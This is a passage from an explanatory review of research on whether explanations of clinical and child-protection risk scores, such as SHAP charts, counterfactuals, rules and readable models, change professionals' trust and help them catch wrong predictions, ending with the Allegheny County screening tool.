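*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that reports how much the prediction would drop without each factor. Occlusion-1's numbers are easy to put into words, but they don't sum to the predicted risk. For one invented patient, a 65-year-old woman with a predicted 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, it attributes 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to indigestion. These three factors alone total 81.6 points, far more than the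 whole risk.

Both methods also depend on the choice of baseline. The baseline patient in that comparison was 40 years old, so Mrs Doyle's age would account for much of her risk of falling. If the baseline were instead the other patients on a ward for older people, her age might account for almost none of it.

The remaining two ways use a threshold instead of dividing up the risk. A counterfactual explanation shows what change would move the prediction across the threshold, as in "the risk would be below 15% if she had not fallen recently". A rule gives the facts that are enough to keep the prediction on its current side, as in "if she has had a recent fall and takes a sleeping tablet, the risk is above 25%". In a model with many factors, changes to the factors outside the rule are then unlikely to move the prediction across the threshold.

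All these explanations describe the model, not the causes of falls. Suppose doctors prescribe sleeping tablets mainly to patients who are restless at night, and restless patients fall when they get out of bed. The model will then predict a higher risk for patients on the tablets, even if the tablets do no harm. Stopping the tablets would lower the patient's predicted risk by 10 points without making a fall less likely. For the same reason, *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* warns that its SHAP rankings are specific to its model and don't establish a biological order of importance.

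Clinicians often want to read the risk factors as causes. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 qualitative studies of hospital staff and found that staff commonly used the listed factors to work out what they could change for the patient, a use most of the models were not designed for.

### Advice with and without reasons

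To find out whether factors increase trust, researchers have to compare the same kind of advice with and without them. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, did this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before operations. They made a decision about a case, saw the tool's advice and then decided again. The advice came as a result only, as a result with SHAP values, or as a result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. Each format covered six written cases, and the order of the formats varied between clinicians, all of whom used all three. These are the average scores:

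| | Result only | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust (maximum 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (maximum 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (maximum 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The scores rose with each added explanation. Clinicians did not find the fuller displays more complex, and their rating of whether they would like to use the system frequently rose from 2.97 out of 5 with the result only to 4.08 with both explanations. Senior doctors changed most. Their weight of advice was 0.34 for the result only, compared with 0.51 for residents (doctors in training), but both groups reached 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Yaniv found that knowledgeable people tend to discount advice more, but here that difference disappeared once the advice came with reasons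 a clinician could recognise.

However, trust and reliance did not always rise together. In surgical departments, trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9, much as it did elsewhere, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not statistically significant. In emergency departments, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These subgroups are small, so the difference between them could be partly due to chance.

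The experiment can't show what made the clinical explanation effective, because the clinicians who saw it always saw the SHAP values too and so had more to read. A hospital therefore can't tell from these results whether it could drop the SHAP chart and keep the explanation.

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) expected a similar result in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* but didn't find one. They gave 32 anaesthetists and intensive care physicians in Vienna the records of 59 real, critically ill patients. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then estimated again. They also had to decide which patients would get an intensive care bed during a pandemic shortage. They had four hours for all 59 patients.

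For each patient, the physicians saw the same preset estimate, shown at random either with or without its most influential factors. They believed that the two versions came from different AI systems. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians ignored the advice in 30% of cases, and when they did adjust their own estimates, they typically moved them halfway toward the advice.

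Months later, Laxar and colleagues asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median trust rating of 4 out of 10 to the unexplained system and 7 to the explained one, although the explained system had influenced them no more than the unexplained one.

The two experiments probably disagree partly because the explanations in Vienna were poor. The display mixed real factors with fictional ones and generated all their values at random, and the physicians questioned some of what they saw. They also had only about three minutes per patient. The effect may also have been too small for the study to detect. SHAP alone added only about 0.1 to the weight of advice in the blood-product experiment, and Laxar and colleagues had planned their study to detect a difference of 0.2. But their result was slightly in the opposite direction, so a larger sample would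 not necessarily have found a benefit.

In two other studies, professionals liked seeing reasons but did not follow the advice more often. Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive care clinicians considered sepsis advice more useful with a chart of factors, but chose the model's treatment about as often with the chart as without it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, with a short reason like "reduction of overstaffing". Nurses and planners generally liked the reasons, but the reasons had no significant effect on how often they accepted the suggestions or how confident they felt.

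### Which explanations clinicians prefer

When a tool explains its prediction, clinicians seem to prefer a list of factors with a weight for each. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five realistic patients whom a model had classed as at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order: a list of weighted factors, a counterfactual and a rule. After each explanation, they rated how strongly they agreed that it had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

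Weighted factors averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. All three averages were significantly above neutral (0), and weighted factors scored significantly higher than the other two. But even the highest average was only about halfway between neutral and "I agree somewhat". When the clinicians rated each type again at the end of the survey, the order was the same but the differences were no longer significant.

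Brown and colleagues also measured whether the explanations changed what clinicians thought about the patients. The clinicians first ranked the five facts they considered most important and could revise the ranking after each explanation. On average, they changed fewer than one of the five positions (0.81 after seeing weighted factors, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual).

The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can rank the three types of explanation but gives only weak evidence that any of them increases trust. Asking people whether an explanation has increased their trust also encourages them to say yes. The model had classed every patient as high risk, so participants never saw a low-risk prediction.

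Haas and colleagues found a stronger preference in interviews with twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The interviewers showed each of them one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure, calculated from seven blood values, with the same three types of explanation. Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked the quick overview its coloured bars gave them, although several needed help with the labels and units.

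The counterfactuals appeared as a table of three hypothetical sets of blood values, and six participants at first mistook them for measurements of the same patient over time. Some participants saw the table as a guide to treatment, which alarmed others. One cardiologist worried that a colleague might give a transfusion because a row showed lower risk with higher haemoglobin, and pointed out that one of the suggested sodium levels "would be incompatible with life". The rule used only two blood values, and the internist said of it, "I already knew that." Ten participants ranked the rule last.

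Many clinicians want more than one type of explanation. Eight of the 15 interviewees wanted a combination, typically the SHAP chart first with the counterfactuals a click away, and 18 of the 39 clinicians surveyed by Brown and colleagues also wanted more than one type. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, each judged three cases and preferred a combined explanation in 30 of the 42 responses. Combining types doesn't have to mean showing more detail, since 30 of the clinicians Brown and colleagues surveyed wanted to see only the few most important factors.

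### Content or format?

Haas and colleagues compared a bar chart, a table of numbers and a line of text in their interviews, so the clinicians may have preferred the chart for its format rather than the kind of information in it. Rago and colleagues tried to separate format from information by showing SHAP values as a chart, and Occlusion-1 values either as a chart or as a list of sentences such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". Participants were 94 members of the public and 69 British medical students. Each saw the SHAP chart and one of the Occlusion-1 versions, and rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it.

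Both groups felt they understood the sentences better than the SHAP chart, by 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students. The Occlusion-1 chart had no significant advantage over the SHAP chart in either group, which suggests that the wording helped more than the simpler method did. Members of the public also rated the sentences about a point higher than a chart of the same numbers, while the students rated the two about equally.

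The public trusted the sentences more than the SHAP chart. Among the students, the only significant difference in trust favoured the Occlusion-1 chart over the SHAP chart, so the method seems to have mattered more to them than the format. The evidence that format matters is therefore strongest for the public's sense of understanding and weakest for trust among the students, the group closest to practising doctors.

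People can also feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. Rago and colleagues asked participants which of four descriptions of the percentages was correct. For SHAP, both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing, even though they rated their own understanding at around 6 out of 10 on average.

Van Dort and colleagues report that hospital staff wanted tables or simple graphs instead of paragraphs, but that in four of the studies staff struggled with SHAP plots or values. One participant complained of "too many dots in the plot", and another, shown the values, said "I am not a mathematician". The cardiologists who liked SHAP saw a plain bar chart of seven blood values, with an interviewer there to explain it. A short list of sentences and a simple bar chart may both succeed because a busy person can read either in a few seconds.

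### What the reviews found

Reviews find that explanations raise trust more often than not, but the effect is neither large nor dependable. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured the effect on practising clinicians. Five found that explanations increased trust, two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

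The count overstates the strength of the evidence, because all ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured their trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust them. Explanations may create trust, but people who already trust a tool may also rate its results as more explainable.

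Results look better for medical images, where an explanation usually highlights the part of the picture that influenced the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 assessments of trust. Trust increased in 24 of them, and the effects were mixed in seven. In one study trust fell because the highlighting marked the wrong places, an error a radiologist can see at once. A nurse has no comparable way to see that "+7" is the wrong number for a sleeping tablet.

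Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of many kinds of user and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Squaring that correlation shows that the two measures share about 4% of their variation. So if this figure applied to nurses, a hospital could predict very little about how much each nurse trusted a tool from how explainable that nurse found it.

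### Why a list of factors might persuade

In the blood-product experiment, clinicians gave the advice more weight when they saw more of the reasoning behind it, which fits Yaniv's view that people discount advice when they can't see the reasons for it. The Vienna experiment suggests that the quality of the reasons also matters, because physicians who saw dubious ones gave the advice no extra weight. Good reasons could increase the weight people give to advice in several ways.

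The best-supported possibility is that clinicians check whether the factors match what they expected. Ten of the 15 people Haas and colleagues interviewed remarked that the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical view. One of them, looking at the blood marker at the top, said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in HIV care, similarly found that clinicians judged a tool by continually comparing it with their own reasoning. An unfamiliar factor can raise doubts about the tool. In one of the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a clinician said that repeatedly seeing an unknown biomarker would raise the question of whether the system was producing "utter nonsense" or had found something that doctors didn't know.

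A match between the listed risk factors and those a clinician expects is only modest evidence that a prediction is accurate. Almost any falls model will list a recent fall, even a model that estimates the risk at twice its true level. The reaction to the two-value rule also shows that clinicians want to see more than the factors they expect. The cardiologists seem to have been most comfortable with a chart that listed a familiar factor first, followed by several others.

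Risk factors may also make a prediction more convincing by tying it to a particular patient. A nurse may reasonably wonder how much Mrs Doyle resembles the group of patients behind an "18%" risk, but "Fall at home seven weeks ago" is plainly about her. One of the cardiologists said that a probability of 83% meant little without knowing how far it had risen from the patient's starting value. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A direct test would compare showing the patient's own factors with showing a general list of the model's inputs. One study that included both, described by Rosenbacke and colleagues, found that clinicians considered neither as understandable as counterfactuals or examples of similar patients.

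A list of factors may increase trust simply by making a tool look thorough. The Vienna physicians remembered trusting the explained system more, although both systems gave identical advice and the values in the explanations were random. Some of that difference may come from faulty memory, since at least seven months had passed and people may assume in hindsight that they trusted the system that gave reasons. The appearance of thoroughness could also explain why the medical students trusted explanations without being able to say what the percentages meant. Rollwagen and colleagues similarly concluded that reasons for a shift change worked partly as a reassuring cue.

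An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing clinicians the same prediction with different lists of equal length: factors they would expect, genuine factors that would surprise them, general inputs to the model, and patient details that did not affect the result. If the irrelevant details raised trust as much as the genuine factors, the appearance of thoroughness would account for most of the increase, and a hospital could raise its staff's trust scores by displaying information that had no bearing on the prediction.

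## Does seeing the factors help professionals notice a wrong prediction?

Users need to trust a tool less when it is wrong, and many people hope that showing users the factors will help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning. A clinician receives unsafe advice with an explanation, notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it that would justify the advice, and rejects the advice. This fails if the explanation contains no sign of the error, if the clinician doesn't look at it, or if the clinician sees the sign but follows the advice anyway.

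### Errors that a list exposes and errors that it can't

Suppose a clerk enters another patient's diagnosis of Parkinson's disease in Mrs Doyle's record, and her predicted risk of a fall rises from 18% to 34%. On its own, 34% looks plausible for an 84-year-old who walks with a frame. But the list of factors now begins with "Parkinson's disease". A nurse who has seen no sign of the disease and finds no drugs for it on the medication chart has good reason to reject the figure, and can tell that the correct one is probably lower.

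Now suppose the record is correct, but Mrs Doyle's glasses broke in the ambulance and she can barely see the floor. The model has no input for eyesight, so it still predicts 18% and lists the recent fall, the sleeping tablet and the drop in blood pressure. Every item is true and relevant, so nothing on the screen gives the nurse a reason to doubt the figure. Even a nurse who knows about the glasses might assume the 18% allows for them. A list of all the model's inputs would be more useful here than the list of Mrs Doyle's risk factors, because the nurse could see that eyesight isn't on it.

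A model can also weigh correct facts badly. If the list gives Mrs Doyle's age as the main factor, the nurse can spot a mistake only by knowing how much age should count.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a tool lacks the decisive fact. The 23 participants, mostly doctors, used CORONET, which recommends whether to admit or discharge cancer patients who have COVID-19. CORONET estimates how severe the infection will become but doesn't account for separate emergencies caused by the cancer or its treatment.

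The participants decided whether to discharge ten invented patients. They saw only CORONET's recommendation and score for the first five, but for the other five they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. Each set included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. In the first set, this was Daniel, who had kidney problems three days after chemotherapy, and 65% of participants discharged him. In the second, it was Christine, who had also recently had chemotherapy, and 48% discharged her.

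The explanation may have helped, but Daniel and Christine were different patients, and the results for their cases differed by only four decisions. Nearly half the participants still followed the wrong advice when they could see the factors, even though the case description mentioned the chemotherapy.

One reason may be confirmation bias, in which people notice the factors that support their view and skip the rest. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of this in how long participants took. Those who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, though that difference was not statistically significant. The explained cases came last, so practice could also account for the faster agreement.

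### Do clinicians catch planted errors?

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a much larger experiment, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A model rated how likely each cause was. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used.

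The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, adds that each clinician saw three cases with biased predictions. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmap explaining its prediction could then show a sign of the error by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to the diagnosis.

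Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 with a heatmap. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not prevent the decline. Without heatmaps, the loss from a biased prediction was about four times the gain from an accurate one. At those rates, showing predictions would lower overall accuracy if the model were biased in over a fifth of cases.

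Sarah Jabbour thought the problem was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians who see a heatmap over the bones aren't told that the model is using age as a shortcut. A factor list could make this explicit with "aged over 80", but that might not alarm them either, because pneumonia really is more common in old people. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about heatmaps but weaker evidence about lists. The antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues used written details from the patient's history, but these didn't protect clinicians from wrong recommendations either.

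Nagendran and colleagues studied whether clinicians look at the explanation at all. They built a simulated intensive care ward in London with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Physicians wore eye-tracking glasses and treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI system, and then confirmed or changed their doses.

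The researchers invented the six recommendations and made two of them dangerous. One of these sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Each recommendation came with four explanations: the five most important factors, a comparison with other doses, the predicted effect on the risk of death, and the past cases that had influenced the system most.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians who took part, although the glasses produced usable data for only 19. The physicians were asked whether they would stop each recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe treatments and 29% of the safe ones, so they clearly distinguished between the two, though far from perfectly.

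The explanations don't seem to be why physicians noticed unsafe advice. The 19 physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that the study was too small to distinguish from chance. Physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. How useful they said an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

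Most likely, the physicians compared the recommended dose with the one they had just chosen and noticed it was far off. That works for extreme doses, which the researchers had chosen on purpose, but it may not work for an error of 20%. The explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely might not have revealed much. Because every physician saw the explanations, the study can't show how many errors they would have caught without them.

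### Differences between individuals

An average can hide that an explanation helps some people and hinders others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They did this for 65 images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image with similar parts of earlier scans. The model's estimates were off by 9.4 days on average, with no errors planted by the researchers.

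The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3, but this further drop was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction and to 88.5% with an added heatmap, but the second gain was not significant.

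Six sonographers were more accurate with explanations and four were less accurate, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6. The participant who improved by 7.1 days wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust and understanding. This person's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of the images without explanations and 98% with them. Another participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing the model's estimates. That person's error grew by 4.4 days.

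Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. People who improved more tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (correlation 0.74), but they gave those ratings afterwards, so a hospital can't use them to decide in advance who should see explanations. Some of the variation between people is probably also chance. Nobody repeated the task without explanations, so we don't know how much each person's results would have changed anyway.

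Nicolson and colleagues also measured something close to error detection. They counted reliance as appropriate when a participant moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than their own, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. Participants' confidence in their estimates was slightly but significantly higher with explanations.

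The sonographers were skilled, but the task was unfamiliar. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head and are not trained to judge it by eye. Explanations might be more useful to people who already know what counts as a good reason.

### Would a readable model do better?

Defenders of simple models can answer that much of this evidence concerns explanations added to a model afterwards, rather than models simple enough to understand directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an added explanation can't always match the model, because if it did, it could replace the model. A nurse who sees a strange factor in such an explanation can't tell whether the model is wrong or only the explanation. *Not being able to say why you see a 2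 doesn’t excuse* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that explanations can also be inconsistent for the same inputs and outputs.

A points score avoids both problems. Rudin also argues that when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as diagnoses and past events, a readable model can often be about as accurate as an opaque one. If so, a hospital would lose little accuracy by choosing the readable model.

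The objection applies to the SHAP charts in the CORONET study. It applies less to the sonographers' model, which worked by making the comparisons it displayed. The display was still a simplification, because its four comparisons covered about 80% of the model's reasoning on average. Several participants couldn't see why the model rated the images as similar, so an explanation can accurately reflect how a model works and still be one that a professional can't assess.

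In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how people use a model simple enough for anyone to read. Across four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same prediction. The researchers varied whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula. The two-factor formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

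People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in its predictions than people who saw the eight-factor model without its formula. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely, although everyone would have done better on average by copying it.

To test whether people would notice a wrong prediction, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. Participants who were shown the formula could see what caused the mistake, yet they corrected the prediction less than participants who weren't shown it. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

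In the third experiment, however, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the error about as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments, and that making their own estimates first had led participants to notice it.

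In the fourth experiment, half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant. The researchers attribute the effect to information overload, but the formula had only two factors. People may have corrected the model less simply because they were studying the formula instead of the apartment.

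The participants were not estate agents, and a nurse may well notice an unusual patient sooner than a lay person notices an unusual apartment. But lay people may have trouble judging tools in general. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and a co-author, lay participants could not judge a risk assessment's accuracy under any condition, and they did not adjust their reliance on it to its performance.

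Paid staff can make the opposite mistake. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, whose staff decide how many of each product to send to each store. Sara Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

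For half the decisions, staff received recommendations from a readable algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus data such as promotions and holidays. Staff overruled the readable algorithm more often. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, this led to more stores running out of stock, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

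In interviews, staff described coming up with explanations for the readable algorithm's surprising numbers, then rejecting the numbers because of those explanations. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. Staff had nothing to troubleshoot in the opaque model, but they also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from readability and how much from the colleagues' involvement.

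Lay people did not correct a readable model enough when it was wrong, and Tapestry's retail staff too often overruled a readable model that was right. Neither result suggests that people who can read a model will know when to believe it. But neither experiment tested clinicians or social workers, and a points score made of familiar risk factors might work better for them than a sales average did for Tapestry's staff.

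Rudin's case for interpretable models is stronger when people check a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew that their model would misprice an apartment with three bathrooms because they could see that its formula added $350,000 per bathroom. They remark that finding such a weakness in an opaque model would have been harder. A hospital could likewise have someone go through a falls score line by line and look for patients whose risk it would get wrong. That person would have time to think about the formula because no patient would be waiting.

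### Designs that might help people notice errors

The apartment experiments suggest warning users about unusual cases. A second program could compare each patient with the records used to train the model and flag anyone who looks very different, which would direct attention to the patient rather than the model. In the experiment, though, the researchers knew which apartments were odd and wrote the warnings themselves. A real program would miss some unusual patients and flag some ordinary ones, and staff who saw too many false warnings might start to ignore all of them, including the correct ones.

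Another option is to have professionals record their own judgement before the tool shows its prediction. The third apartment experiment gives some support for this. The intensive care physicians also committed to a dose first, and they caught most of the dangerous doses. Neither study compared people who gave a first estimate with otherwise identical people who didn't, so the evidence is only suggestive. The extra step also takes time, so it would be easier to justify for a decision to remove a child from home than for a falls score that nurses see for every patient.

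Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose, but did not test, hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them. Nicolson and colleagues suggest training people to use explanations and linking the explanations to diagnostic guidelines. Training may need to be thorough, because some of the sonographers found the explanations confusing even after receiving written instructions and demonstration videos.

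A second opinion could catch errors that no display reveals. In the intensive care simulation, physicians could ask for a senior colleague's view. If every request about an unsafe recommendation had led to its rejection, the share stopped would have risen from 83% to 92%, an increase just short of statistical significance. Junior physicians asked for help far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that relied on voluntary requests would check its senior physicians less often. In some of the unsafe cases, Festor and colleagues also had the nurse try to talk physicians out of their decisions, which worked only 5% of the time. This resistance protects patients when the physician is right, but it would make a mistaken physician hard to correct.

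None of this supplies a fact missing from the model's input, but a tool could state what it leaves out. A falls score could carry the line "does not take eyesight into account", so the nurse would know to allow for the broken glasses. For Daniel and Christine, the equivalent line would have been "does not consider complications of chemotherapy".

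## How have child protection workers used risk scores?

Most of the experiments described so far used invented cases, so they can't show how people treat a tool after years of working with it. Research in child protection covers this longer-term use. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a computed risk score for its hotline staff in August 2016, and researchers have since interviewed those staff, watched them work and analysed tens of thousands of their decisions.

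### How the Allegheny tool works

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County handles reports of concern about a child from people such as teachers, doctors and relatives. The county must investigate any report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. Most reports allege neglect instead, and staff can choose whether to investigate those. A screener reviews the allegations, searches the county's linked records for the people involved and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A caseworker from another office carries out any investigation, and in severe cases a court may order the child's removal from home.

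The tool draws on hundreds of factors about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, contact with courts and jails, and details from the child's birth record. It does not use race. For each child in the home, the tool predicts the chance that a court will order that child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score among the children.

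The number looks more specific than it is. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the developers sorted the predicted probabilities into 20 bands, numbered 1 to 20, so a score of 14 is a rank, not a 14% chance of removal. The original version was vaguer still. It ran two models, one for removal and one for a further report about the same child, and displayed the higher result, so a screener who saw a 17 couldn't tell which event it referred to.

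If the score is at the top of the scale (above 17) and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an override. Since November 2018, a similar notice has recommended against investigating low-scoring reports that involve no young children. Between these extremes, the tool gives a risk score without recommending an action.

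The screen doesn't show the factors, their weights or which family member contributed most to the score. Screeners can look up the underlying records, but they can't see how the model uses them.

Before 2016, screeners could already consult the records, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them and often too little time to read them. The county introduced the score to condense that history. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers chose a two-year horizon to balance the screeners' focus on immediate danger, and required a written reason for each override to make staff stop and reflect. They hid the factors because they worried that staff who understood the model would enter data strategically to get the score they wanted. Yet the county also published documentation of the model online that was more detailed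 than the staff's training.

### How staff guessed at the factors

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. The tool had been in use for about five years, but few could remember anyone explaining which factors it used or how it weighed them. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. Another compared relying on the score to "religious faith".

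So the staff investigated the tool themselves. Screeners read a family's history, bet on the score and then ran the tool to see who was right. They also ran it twice on the same report, once with a particular relative and once without, to see how much that person mattered. This is Occlusion-1 done by hand. Their conclusions were partly right:

| What many of the staff believed | What the model did |
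|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | They generally did |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
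| The current allegation has little or no effect | Its broad category had counted since 2018 |

Staff could not explain some of the scores. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs although the inputs seemed unchanged. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

Hiding the factors may not have prevented the gaming the designers feared. One participant, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, avoided entering too many allegations when they might raise the score unfairly. People who have to guess how a model works can still try to influence its scores, and they may get it wrong.

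Several staff thought they would use the score more if they understood it. One screener wanted to see the three most influential factors, which would make the tool feel like a colleague rather than a boss. But explanations often raised trust without raising reliance in the earlier experiments, so understanding the score may not lead staff to use it more.

### The wrong question

The staff's other main objection was that the tool predicts something they don't need to know. Screeners have to decide whether a child may be in danger now, but the tool estimates whether a court will remove the child within the next two years. Showing staff a list of factors would not have resolved this objection.

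A family's risk score can be higher or lower than the current report warrants. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager reported only for missing school. The family's long record with county services may produce a high score, but truancy doesn't put a 15-year-old in serious danger. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other so often that the number of reports alone raises the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the staff chose to investigate. The tool receives the caller's account only as a broad category such as "neglect", although a language model could now read the screener's notes.

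One screener saw the prediction as circular. Only the county can start a removal, so investigating a family makes removal more likely. A high score then partly reflects how the agency tends to treat similar families, as well as how dangerous the home is.

In a 2018 interview, a deputy director of the county's human services department described the problem as one of trust and said screeners would need time to believe that the scores reflected something real. Kawakami and colleagues disagree. Some staff thought long-term risk was the wrong basis for the decision, while others were willing to consider it but didn't know how. The first group would have no reason to use the forecasts even if a county proved they were perfectly accurate.

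All four supervisors and some of the screeners consulted the score when they were undecided. One screener valued it for reports of a dirty house, where the screener's own standards might bias the decision. But staff generally ignored scores in the middle of the range because they were the hardest to interpret, even though a second opinion would have been most welcome in those cases.

### What staff wanted instead

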